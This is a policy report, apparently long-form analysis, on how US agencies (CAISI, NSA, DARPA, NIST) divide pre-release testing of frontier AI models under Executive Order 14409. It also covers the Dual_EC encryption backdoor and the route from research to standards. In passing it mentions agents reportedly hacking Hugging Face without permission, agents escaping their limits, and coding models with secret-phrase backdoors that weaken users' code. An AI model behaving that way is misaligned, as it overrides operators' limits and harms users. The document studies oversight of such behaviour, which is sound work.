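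More exchange would help even with vocabulary. The Pentagon's manual requires testers to examine attacks by "extraction", which in AI security usually means stealing a model or its training data. But its glossary defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information or features from data, an ordinary step in data processing. A contractor who followed the glossary could test the wrong thing. NIST's taxonomy of attacks already provides more precise terms.

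### What each side has to decide for itself

Military and civilian testers can use the same reliability formula, and both already withhold test data. SABER's method of choosing two very different systems could help CAISI choose office tasks for testing agents. Both sides also recognise that a fixed list of attacks soon becomes outdated. NIST recommends competitions in which people attack real models and adapt to their defences, much as SABER's red team is supposed to do.

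Mission scenarios are much less useful to outsiders. A hospital would learn little from a test in which soldiers search a forest for tanks, because it needs to test AI with its own staff, patients and machines.

Testing against realistic threats raises the same secrecy problem as NNSA's nuclear questions. A realistic test of the drone would use intelligence about an enemy's jammers, and SABER's structure separates such classified work from the rest. Military testers could still share a general lesson, such as that a model fails when two sensors disagree, much as NNSA gave Anthropic its list of warning signs. NSA faces the same limit on what it can share from its tests of frontier models in classified settings.

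Acceptance thresholds depend on the consequences of failure. A unit might accept a cheap scouting drone that fails on one mission in five, because it can send another. It could not accept that rate from a system that distinguishes friendly vehicles from enemy ones. CAISI can measure how often a model errs, but only the organisation that will use the model can decide how many errors it can tolerate.

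## Who tests frontier models before release?

Developers test their own models first. Until June 2026, CAISI was the main government body that tested the most capable models before release, and it asked the security agencies for help when it needed it. Executive Order 14409 then gave those agencies the lead in one part of this testing, measuring how well a model can attack computer systems.

### CAISI in the chair

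CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced the TRAINS taskforce on 20 November 2024. NIST said the taskforce would cover subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members agreed to lend specialists and equipment, and to develop tests and red-team models together. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

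This was convenient for developers, who could deal with one civilian office that would find experts such as nuclear physicists or code-breakers. It was less clear what would happen if CAISI and NSA disagreed about a result, because the chair of a taskforce can convene other agencies but can't overrule them.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it called "far ahead" of others in cybersecurity and gave only to selected organisations. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mythos alarmed governments, banks and utilities and helped prompt the White House to consider a formal review of new models. The day after the press first reported that plan, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that the agreements could bring more resources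 to CAISI, which lacked the big companies' staff and computing power.

A former Anthropic researcher became CAISI's director in April and left within days. AP reports that he was fired. Unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, that the White House had asked him to resign and that some officials saw a connection with the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall, who was director by 5 May, resigned after a few months, and CAISI had found no permanent successor by November.

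### What the order assigns

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its central term is "covered frontier model", a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the government sets in secret. The text in the Federal Register assigns these duties:

| Who acts | Duty | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on National Security Systems; the Pentagon | Give priority to defending national security systems and military networks | 2 July |
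| CISA | Direct civilian agencies to strengthen their defences; help states, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate | 2 July |
| Treasury, with the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA | Form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs | 2 July |
| Office of Management and Budget | Determine whether existing grants can pay for AI that finds software flaws | 2 July |
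| Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 1 August |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA, consulting Commerce and White House officials | Develop a classified cyber benchmark and a voluntary framework for access to models | 1 August |
| NSA's director | Decide which models are covered | No separate date |
| Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI for illegal hacking | Ongoing |

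CAISI chaired TRAINS, and NSA was a member. Under the order, NSA designs the benchmark with Treasury and CISA, and they only have to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director. Before NSA's director designates a model as covered, he must consult the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, CISA and other Pentagon officials, but he does not have to consult Commerce. The order mentions neither CAISI nor TRAINS, so it did not abolish the older arrangement.

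The alarm among banks probably explains the choice of Treasury, which seems an odd fit for this work. The Journal's sources also say Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for security to carry more weight in evaluating models.

A developer that joins the framework can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", who get it early to strengthen their defences. The developer can also help choose these partners. The public may have to wait much longer than 30 days. The order requires confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and safeguards against untrustworthy insiders for any access.

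This part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. A developer may therefore release a covered model without showing it to the testers, or release it after the 30 days whatever they found. However, the clause does not remove powers that agencies hold under other laws. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, a case that developers also have to consider when deciding whether to volunteer.

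The Congressional Research Service also says the framework could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or 30 days is too short. Automated hacking tests could fit into that period, but uplift studies would be much harder to complete in time because they need human participants. The order also leaves unclear who should do the technical work and how to pay for it, since it relies on funds that Congress has already provided. Treasury, for example, had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

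The details of the benchmark could easily decide which models are covered. Suppose the threshold is solving half of a set of secret hacking tasks, and a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on one attempt. It falls far short. If the testers instead allow ten independent attempts and count any success, its chance on each task is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65,

and the model is probably covered. Ten attempts may be the more realistic rule, because an attacker can usually try again, but the threshold means little until someone has chosen the rule. CAISI has already drafted guidance on automated evaluations, which is a practical reason to give Commerce more than a consulting role.

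### The halt to model assessments

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It is addressed to fifteen officials, including the secretaries of defence, energy and the treasury, but not to the commerce secretary. The omission is weak evidence that the White House wanted to demote CAISI, because the memorandum mainly concerns the security agencies' own use of AI. But the memorandum also directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and NSA's AI security centre to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this work could include joint testing and research, for which CAISI already had agreements.

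The following week, the Journal cited unnamed people as saying that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. The people said White House officials had also told CAISI to remove its May announcement of the three new agreements, and that it was still evaluating models internally. Some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the entire administration was working closely together.

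The halt is better documented than the instruction behind it, because Congress was asking about the halt by August. The government finished the framework that month, but AP still described the assessments as stopped in November, which made the reported reason less convincing.

CAISI has stopped publishing reports that give results for named models, like the one on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it still issued general guidance in November. AP's statement that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

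### From the August framework to the December meeting

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an unnamed White House official confirmed the voluntary framework was final and that companies would come to the White House to discuss it, but gave no details of its contents. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", while technology companies pitched ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. Those contracts give companies a reason to cooperate with the government, which makes the framework somewhat less voluntary than its text suggests.

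The White House also told developers in August that the programme would exclude open-weight models, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). The exclusion makes some sense, because anyone can test such a model once it is out, and a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek would be unlikely to submit one to NSA beforehand. But testing before release is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because a developer cannot withdraw published weights as it can a model that runs on its own service.

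Late that month Tim Kosiba, NSA's deputy director, said publicly that his agency wanted "access to all the models". He named no companies and did not confirm whether any had given NSA an unreleased model. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) describes NSA's role in the testing programme as key. But access can mean using a model through the company's service, running it on government computers or using it to probe the security of classified networks, and an agency can do all three without finding out whether the model is safe to release.

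When Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October, he named Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management as leaders alongside Jay Clayton. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. The force answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

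The Super Intelligence Force's charter is known only from press reports. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's report is to cover subjects including standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. It may also address whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

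The force has so far concentrated on the accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an external audit and a review by each company's board. On 3 December officials met the companies to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), citing the White House's statement, reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls and a first meeting of an independent board committee are due by 31 January 2027.

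The December dates indicate when to expect private auditors, whom the companies will choose and pay. They don't assign a task to CAISI or NSA, or establish how anyone will check the auditors' work. An auditor may see much more of a company's work than a government tester does, but it also has an incentive to keep the company as a client, and the companies have not promised to publish what it finds. AP noted in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

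### Why the security agencies might do it better

NSA's main advantage is that it tracks foreign hackers, so it can build tests around the equipment and methods they use. A model that solves hundreds of public security puzzles may fail against the equipment in a real power station, and the reverse is also possible. CAISI could ask NSA for such tests, as it was able to do through TRAINS, but NSA would still have to judge whether they were realistic.

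Keeping the tasks on classified computers also prevents developers from training on them and foreign services from learning from them which weaknesses worry the US government. The security agencies can also act on the results. If a model finds a serious flaw in widely used software, NSA and CISA can help the maker repair it before the model reaches anyone else, and the order's clearinghouse exists for that purpose.

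These advantages depend on access to the model, which a security agency doesn't always have. In June 2026, parts of NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during a supply chain dispute with Anthropic (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). If the model runs on a developer's computers, NSA also risks revealing its questions to the developer, as CAISI does.

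NSA also has an interest in the outcome, since ExecutiveGov describes its talks with developers as a way to acquire the best AI faster. A model's ability to break into computers is dangerous in criminals' hands but useful to an agency that collects foreign intelligence. NSA might therefore measure that ability very well and still be slow to tell the public about it. Concentrating the work is also risky because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, federal systems that hold details of every leading model would be a target for spies.

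### What a civilian centre adds

CAISI published a description of its methods with its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so readers could judge how far to trust the result. Nobody outside government can examine a classified benchmark in this way. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but a hospital choosing a model would not normally receive them.

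A civilian centre can also look at dangers other than hacking. The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that is poor at breaking into computers but can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus would not count as covered. The framework would not provide for the government's 30 days of access to such a model, but CAISI could still ask for the model under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a wider shift from AI safety, which includes aligning models with human values, to AI security, which protects systems from outside threats.

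But the halt weakens the case for CAISI as it stands. CAISI could no longer publish assessments, even though the law hadn't changed, apparently because the White House told it to stop. Its staff may now also report informally to a White House office, if two unnamed former officials who spoke to AP are right. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that has proposed an independent clearinghouse, told AP she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy. Congress could require CAISI to publish its results, with exceptions for secrets. Without such a rule, a civilian tester may be no more open than NSA, although it covers more subjects.

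CAISI has conflicting interests too, since it also works to spread American AI. Some White House advisers worried about delay. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment whichever agency ran it. His warning is a reason to keep tests short and avoid repeating them, but it does not help much in choosing the tester.

### Dividing the work by risk, secrecy or function

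The mission agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation want different things from a test, so the government could divide the work between them. It could assign each agency a type of risk to test for, separate classified tests from unclassified ones, or have several agencies do different jobs within the same test. The table applies each option to four dangers.

| Danger | By risk | By classification | By function |
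|---|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into networks | NSA | CAISI uses public tasks, NSA secret ones | NSA writes the tasks; CAISI checks the method and reports |
| A model helps a novice make a biological weapon | CAISI | Mostly CAISI | Biologists write the tasks; CAISI runs them and reports |
| An agent hacks its way out of its limits | NSA or CAISI | Depends on the target | NSA judges the attack, CAISI the loss of control |
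| A coding model has a hidden fault | NSA or CAISI | Depends on how officials learned of the fault | NSA describes the threat; NIST runs the detector |

Dividing the work by risk puts experts in charge of their own subject, and the Energy Department is almost the only option for nuclear weapons. The division works less well when one event involves two risks. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, they showed both that they could attack a company and that they would do so without permission. NSA might record the attack as a cyber capability, and CAISI might never see the evidence that the agents acted without permission. Testers could miss the hidden fault in the same way, because the model quietly weakens its own user's code, while the order's benchmark measures a model's ability to attack systems.

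A division by classification already exists in outline, since NIST gives CAISI the lead in unclassified evaluations of national security risks. It is easy to administer because it follows security clearances. But it sorts tests by the secrecy of the material rather than by the danger, and an unclassified test can become classified partway through. Suppose CAISI gives a model ordinary hospital software, and the model finds a flaw that would let a stranger change patients' prescriptions. Publishing the result would help criminals. If CAISI then has to hand the test to NSA, the developer must start again with a new tester in what remains of the 30 days.

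This division would also let the security agencies increase their share of the work by classifying more of it. It would separate the work more strictly than CAISI's agreements do, since those agreements cover classified testing too.

Dividing the work by function avoids most of these problems. NSA would write the secret cyber tasks and judge whether a successful attack mattered. CAISI would arrange access with the developer, set the number of attempts in advance, check the statistics and publish whatever was not secret. In the hospital case, CAISI would continue the test while NSA and CISA helped repair the software, so nobody would have to start again. CAISI could then report that the model had found a serious flaw without describing it. TRAINS was close to this arrangement, but it lacked a rule for settling disagreements.

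This option would take more resources than the other two. CAISI would need staff with high security clearances, which would be hard for such a small centre, and each handover between agencies would use up some of the 30 days. The most likely dispute is over the published summary, because NSA could call almost any sentence in it sensitive. One possible rule would let NSA remove details that help an attacker but not change the score or the conclusion, and would give a named official a week to settle disputes. The rule would not bind the White House, though, and the Journal reports that the order to stop publishing came from there, not from NSA.

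## Is the division of labour in cybersecurity a usable model?

After a long dispute over which agency should secure computers, the government reached a settlement that has mostly lasted. NIST writes security standards for civilian federal systems. NSA protects national security systems, such as those carrying classified information. DARPA funds long-range research that anyone may use. AI lacks much of what makes this arrangement work, but NIST's lessons from working with NSA apply directly to AI testing.

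### How Congress drew the line

In 1984 President Reagan gave NSA control over all government computers that held "sensitive but unclassified" information, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by EPIC, a privacy group critical of NSA. Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987 in response because it did not want a military intelligence agency to control unclassified information.

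The act made NIST responsible for the security standards of civilian federal systems and left NSA to give technical advice. The Commerce secretary could make the standards "compulsory and binding" on agencies. The president could overrule the secretary but couldn't delegate that power, and he had to notify two congressional committees if he used it.

In March 1989 NIST and NSA signed a memorandum on how to apply the act. They set up a working group, with three members from each agency, to review new security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the matter to the defence and commerce secretaries, and it could then go to the president. Nobody could act on the issue in the meantime. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) quotes NIST's acting director, Raymond Kammer, defending the agreement as "a structure for discussions" when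 national security and civilian needs conflicted.

Congress's auditors were less comfortable with the memorandum. Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, told a House subcommittee that NSA seemed to have gained more than an adviser's role. NSA could delay a NIST project by disagreeing with it. It could also get the president to block a standard before the Commerce secretary issued it, without the notice to Congress that the act required. NIST replied that the review covered only plans for new research, not finished standards. Socolar answered that even this gave NSA a significant part in work that Congress had assigned to NIST.

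Congress replaced the 1987 act with the Federal Information Security Management Act in 2002, according to The IT Law Wiki. NIST kept responsibility for civilian standards, and the new law required it to consult agencies such as NSA, as NIST explained in 2014. A 2010 version of the memorandum kept the early review but dropped the 60-day deadline and the route to the president.

Civilian and security agencies share more methods than this division suggests. NSA has approved some of NIST's encryption methods for information classified up to Top Secret, and the Pentagon manages its cybersecurity risks with a NIST framework. In both cases, a civilian agency wrote the method in public and the security agencies chose to adopt it.

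### The open contest for an encryption standard

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without a secret key. NIST's predecessor published the Data Encryption Standard in 1977 with a 56-bit key. The proposed key had 64 bits, but NSA argued for 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so removing eight made the key 256 times easier to guess. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, knew of no technical reason for the cut, but he credited NSA with strengthening another part of the design. His assessment is one of seven by outside experts in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology.

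NIST chose the replacement differently. In September 1997 it invited candidates for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The following year it accepted 15 and asked researchers to help analyse them (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999, *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*). Every entry had to support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. A machine that could try all 56-bit keys in one second would need about 150 trillion years to try all 128-bit keys.

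Cryptographers attacked the entries in two rounds. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen (Jackson, 2000, *NIST selects algorithm for a new Advanced Encryption Standard*). The final standard followed in December 2001, a little over four years after the call for entries.

The contest gave outsiders good reasons to trust the winner. Rival designers were among the people most able to find a flaw in Rijndael, and they would have gained from publishing one. NSA had not designed Rijndael, so it had no chance to build in a weakness. NSA did simulate how the finalists would perform in hardware, but its report became public in May 2000, while NIST was still deciding, so anyone who distrusted NSA could check the figures.

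Public review makes a planted weakness in an encryption method much harder to hide. It can't prove that the method is secure, because NSA or another intelligence service might know of an unpublished attack. Vint Cerf of Google, another of the seven experts, called the AES process a prime example of openness.

### How a suspect generator became a standard

NIST abandoned that approach for Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator of random-looking numbers. Encryption programs need keys that nobody can predict, and they usually make them by using a generator to stretch a short, unpredictable seed into as many bits as they need. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys.

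Dual_EC uses two public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The generator holds a secret number *s*, produces its output from the point *sQ*, and takes its next secret number from the point *sP*. An outsider who sees the output learns neither secret number.

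The trouble starts if whoever supplied the points chose a secret number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. That person can take the point *sQ* and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

This gives the generator's next secret number and therefore all its later output. To everyone else, *P* and *Q* look like two ordinary points.

NSA supplied both the generator and the points. In 2005 researchers discovered that such a trapdoor was possible, and NIST learned of it that year through X9, the private standards committee where it was working with NSA on the generator. In 2006 researchers also showed that the output was slightly biased. The obvious remedy was to discard more bits of each output. This would also have made the trapdoor impractical, because its owner has to guess the missing bits to reconstruct *sQ*. If 16 bits are missing, a computer can quickly try all of the roughly 65,000 possibilities,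 but if 100 are missing, there are about 10^30.

NSA said the remedy was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this. NIST also kept NSA's points, because the Pentagon already used the generator and NIST's staff thought a trapdoor unlikely. NIST added a method for users to generate their own points and prove that they held no trapdoor. But it recommended the original points, and a product had to include them to pass NIST's validation programme for Dual_EC. More than 50 validated products implemented the generator.

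In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days, NIST told everyone to stop using Dual_EC. Felten considered it "highly likely" that NSA had created a trapdoor, although he thought NIST had acted in good faith. The evidence is circumstantial, since no published document contains the number *d*. Felten also argued that the suspected weakness exposed users to criminals and foreign spies as well as to NSA. FedScoop's *NIST ups transparency in new crypto standards* supports this argument, reporting that someone exploited the backdoor to manipulate firewalls made by Juniper Networks.

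NIST's staff told the experts that NIST had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

### What NIST changed

Kelsey (2015), who worked on the standard at NIST, admitted in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that NIST lacked specialists in elliptic curves and relied on NSA for that expertise. He also said that the small group editing the standard had ignored or played down outside criticism, and that NIST had kept poor records.

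NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and be able to assess NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Under the new rules, NIST names NSA staff as authors when they help to write a document. Previously, it sometimes only thanked them in the acknowledgements. NIST considers an algorithm from NSA only after public review, and it publishes its answers to all public comments. In the final version of its process, NIST (2016) also committed to stating precisely and formally what each method is supposed to protect against.

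Kelsey doubted that these rules would be enough to prevent another Dual_EC. He put more weight on independent expertise and a change of culture at NIST. CAISI's turnover of directors and staff could leave it short of such expertise. If it can't judge an NSA test for itself, it will have to accept or refuse the test without knowing whether it is sound, whatever procedures it follows.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

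The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that ran from 2023 to 2025, is the clearest example of DARPA's part in the arrangement. Teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers narrowed 42 teams to seven finalists and gave each finalist $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credits for language models. The finalists' systems then ran unaided for about 143 hours.

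The organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs, including the web tool curl and software for handling medical images. They wrote most of these flaws by hand so that the language models could not have seen them in training. To prove that a flaw existed, a system had to supply an input that made the program fail, for example by crashing it. A repair earned up to six points and a proof up to two, because the organisers wanted to reward what most helps a program's maintainers.

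DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the final results, which DARPA corrected after first overstating the number of planted flaws.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |
| Real, previously unreported flaws found | – | 18 |
| Repairs offered for the real flaws | – | 11 |

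The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair and cost about $152 per task. These results pool the work of seven systems, so a maintainer who runs only one should expect to find fewer flaws. Part of the improvement since the semifinal may come from a change in the rules. In the semifinal, a team could submit a repair only for a flaw it had found itself, whereas in the final the organisers checked each repair against every team's proofs. All 11 repairs for real flaws were for programs written in Java, and the teams submitted none for the six real flaws in programs written in C, according to CyberScoop.

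A team lost only 6% of its score on a task if half of its submissions were wrong. This encouraged teams to try new techniques, but a volunteer maintainer would soon stop reading reports that were wrong half the time.

DARPA planned for how the systems would be used after the competition, which it had done much less for GARD's tools. All seven finalists agreed to release their systems as open source, and four did so on the day of the results. DARPA and its partner, the health research agency ARPA-H, set aside $1.4 million in prizes for teams that used the technology in critical infrastructure software. By April 2026 the winning team was working with the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation on a common platform for such systems, according to Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community*. Georgia Tech is part of that team and its account describes what the team aims to do,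 so it is evidence of a handover but not yet of wide use.

In this case DARPA's teams gave their results to open-source developers without waiting for a NIST standard. That route would also suit the hidden-fault detector. If a detector found the secret phrase, anyone could type it and see whether the coding model added a security hole, just as anyone can rerun an input that crashes a program.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

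The arrangement in cybersecurity rests on four premises. The table tests each of them against AI as it stood in December 2026.

| Premise | In cybersecurity | For AI | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear line between civilian and security systems | Depends on what a system is for | The same model may serve both sides | For systems in use, not for frontier models |
| Testable specifications | Published algorithms with known correct outputs | Few specifications for behaviour | For narrow tasks only |
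| Accredited laboratories | A validation programme since 1995 | Tests by developers, agencies and hired auditors | Not yet |
| A law that binds agencies to the standards | Core standards are mandatory for civilian federal systems | NIST's AI framework is voluntary | For ordinary computer security only |

Congress's 1987 division between civilian and national security systems could still apply to AI built into a hospital's records or a missile's guidance computer, which are easy to tell apart. It doesn't settle who should test a frontier model, because the developer may sell the same model to the hospital and the Pentagon, and the model's ability to break into networks doesn't depend on who uses it. Executive Order 14409 reverses the 1987 roles for one kind of test, since NSA helps to lead work on the cyber benchmark and the Commerce Department is only consulted.

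The second premise matters most. NIST published test values for AES, so a laboratory can encrypt a known text with a known key, compare the result with the right answer, and fail the product if a single bit is wrong. Testers have no such answer for "the agent stays within its operator's limits", because they would first have to agree what the limits are in thousands of situations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop raised another difficulty, which is that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, making incidents hard to reproduce. The workshop's report concludes that procedures for responding to incidents in conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In a review published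 in March, CAISI found similar gaps in how organisations monitor AI after release (NIST, 2026).

NIST could precisely specify some parts of AI testing, such as what a test report must contain, how many attempts a model gets at each task, and how to record an agent's actions. A laboratory could then check that a developer had tested its model properly, but this would not establish that the model was safe.

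Cryptographers accept a similar limit. A correct implementation of AES is secure only if AES is, and their confidence in AES comes from years of failed attacks on its published design. Most frontier developers keep their models' weights secret, so the public can't attack the models in the same way. A four-year contest would also be of little use for a model that its developer replaces within months. A contest between evaluation methods or fault detectors would be more practical, because researchers can publish them and they may outlast any one model.

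Testing laboratories are easier to set up than specifications are to write. NIST has run a validation programme for encryption products since 1995, with accredited private laboratories doing the testing. AI has no equivalent yet, although the proposed Frontier Act provides for licensed assessors. But a certificate can mean little if the standard behind it is flawed. Products using Dual_EC passed validation because they followed the standard, including its suspect elliptic-curve points. An AI laboratory that checked developers against a weak test would give the same false assurance.

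The last premise is the only one that Congress could make true by itself. The law makes NIST's core standards mandatory for federal systems outside national security, once the Commerce secretary approves them. An agency's chatbot runs on a federal computer system, so those standards already apply to its encryption. They help protect the data that people give the chatbot, but they don't address whether it follows instructions or can be prompted to cause harm.

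Congress could give AI standards the same legal force, but doing so would be risky before NIST has something precise to require. A binding rule would spread any mistakes in the standards, and NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology heard that old encryption standards can remain in systems long after NIST withdraws them. The law would also bind only the agencies. Private companies use AES by choice, largely because they trust it, and the cybersecurity arrangement would not give CAISI a right to test a developer's model.

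### Cooperation on incident guidance

NIST and NSA can still work together where these premises fail. For example, CAISI, NSA's AI security centre and CISA jointly developed the voluntary incident guidance of October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. Readers know that NSA was involved in the guidance, which they often did not know about the encryption standards.

The guidance is weaker evidence about how the agencies would handle a serious disagreement. NSA may have had an intelligence interest in a flawed random number generator, but has no obvious reason to want companies to respond badly when an AI agent escapes its limits. Its interests and NIST's are much more likely to diverge over tests of a model's hacking ability.

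## How does a research result become a voluntary standard?

NIST, NSA and CISA could publish their October 2026 incident practices as soon as the three agencies agreed. A voluntary consensus standard needs agreement from an open body that also includes members from outside government. Reaching that agreement usually takes years, while a new frontier model appears every few weeks.

### Who agrees, and who has to comply

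| Document | Who has to agree | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Its authors and usually a few reviewers | Nobody |
| NIST guidance | NIST, after public comment | Nobody by itself |
| Consensus standard | The members of an open standards body | Those who accept it by contract, or whom a law obliges to follow it |
| Regulation | An agency with authority from Congress | Everyone the law covers |

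NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) distinguishes NIST's guidance from standards, although people often call the guidance a standard. It uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of a standard: a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". NIST can publish guidance despite an objection it has heard and disagrees with, whereas a standards body must first try to resolve the objection.

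### The route, step by step

The hidden-fault detector would have to pass through seven steps to become part of an international standard:

1. The university team publishes its method in enough detail for others to run it.
2. Other groups try the detector on models the team never saw. Many of TrojAI's detectors did badly at this point.
3. NIST describes the method in draft guidance, takes public comments for two or three months, and revises the text.
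4. A country's standards organisation proposes a new standard. The members of the relevant ISO committee vote on whether to start, and several countries must promise to send experts.
5. The experts write a draft and circulate it to the member countries. They answer the comments and revise the draft until most of the objections are gone.
6. The countries vote on the final text.
7. Companies, buyers or legislators adopt the standard.

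At the main vote, ISO requires approval from at least two-thirds of the active members that vote. No more than a quarter of all the votes may be negative, and abstentions don't count. Suppose 30 active members vote and 21 approve. The draft has 70% support, which meets the first condition, but it fails because the nine negative votes are 30% of the total. It would need 23 approvals to pass. ISO normally allows 18 to 36 months between the start of a project and publication.

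The steps can overlap, and a committee does not have to wait for NIST. But if it starts before anyone has replicated the result, its members have to judge the inventor's claims themselves.

### SC 42 and the subjects that are ready

Most international work on AI standards takes place in SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI. An organisation can comply with it without showing that any particular model is safe.

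Each member country has one vote, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation, casts the American one, so NIST has no vote. NIST sends experts, coordinates the other federal agencies that take part, and edits one project, a data format for reporting AI incidents. It also contributes to SC 42's work on reliability, on risks in generative AI and on a series of testing standards, two parts of which concern red teaming.

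NIST has used outside advice to sort possible subjects for standards by how ready they are. Terminology, testing methods, security and transparency between companies are urgent and ready. Test datasets and conformity assessment (checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard) need more scientific work. Interpretability needs "significant foundational work", which DARPA and NSF are funding through AI Forge.

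By this ranking, it is too early for a standard that tells developers to find hidden faults by examining a model's internal activity. A standard for testing such a detector on withheld models and counting its false alarms is much closer to ready. The committees don't always follow NIST's order, though, since SC 42 already has a project on conformity assessment and NIST contributes to it.

### Why federal agencies prefer consensus standards

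The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless this would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses its own standard instead must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

OMB's Circular A-119 explains how agencies should apply the rule. The 2016 revision lists five features of a consensus body: openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process, and consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. The circular also encourages agencies to send experts to these bodies but tells agencies not to dominate them.

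If SC 42 published a standard for testing fault detectors, an agency that wanted such a test would have to consider that standard before writing its own. Until then, the agency can use NIST's guidance or write its own test, because no consensus standard exists. The act does not require any agency to demand a test, and it does not bind developers. Developers still have a reason to care about the committee's text, because agencies would have to consider it first if they later wrote a test into contracts.

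### How NIST is trying to shorten the route

NIST has several projects that either produce guidance faster or give standards bodies better material to start from.

| Project | Start | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1, on misuse of models | July 2024 | Second draft; comments closed in March 2025 |
| AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests | January 2026 | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 |
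| AI 800-3, on the statistics of test results | February 2026 | Published |
| AI 800-4, on monitoring AI after release | March 2026 | Published |
| SP 2400-801, on measuring uplift | November 2026 | Draft; comments close in February 2027 |
| Zero draft on documentation | March 2025 | First draft in July 2026; comments closed in September |
| Zero draft on testing | March 2025 | Outline only, as of July 2026 |
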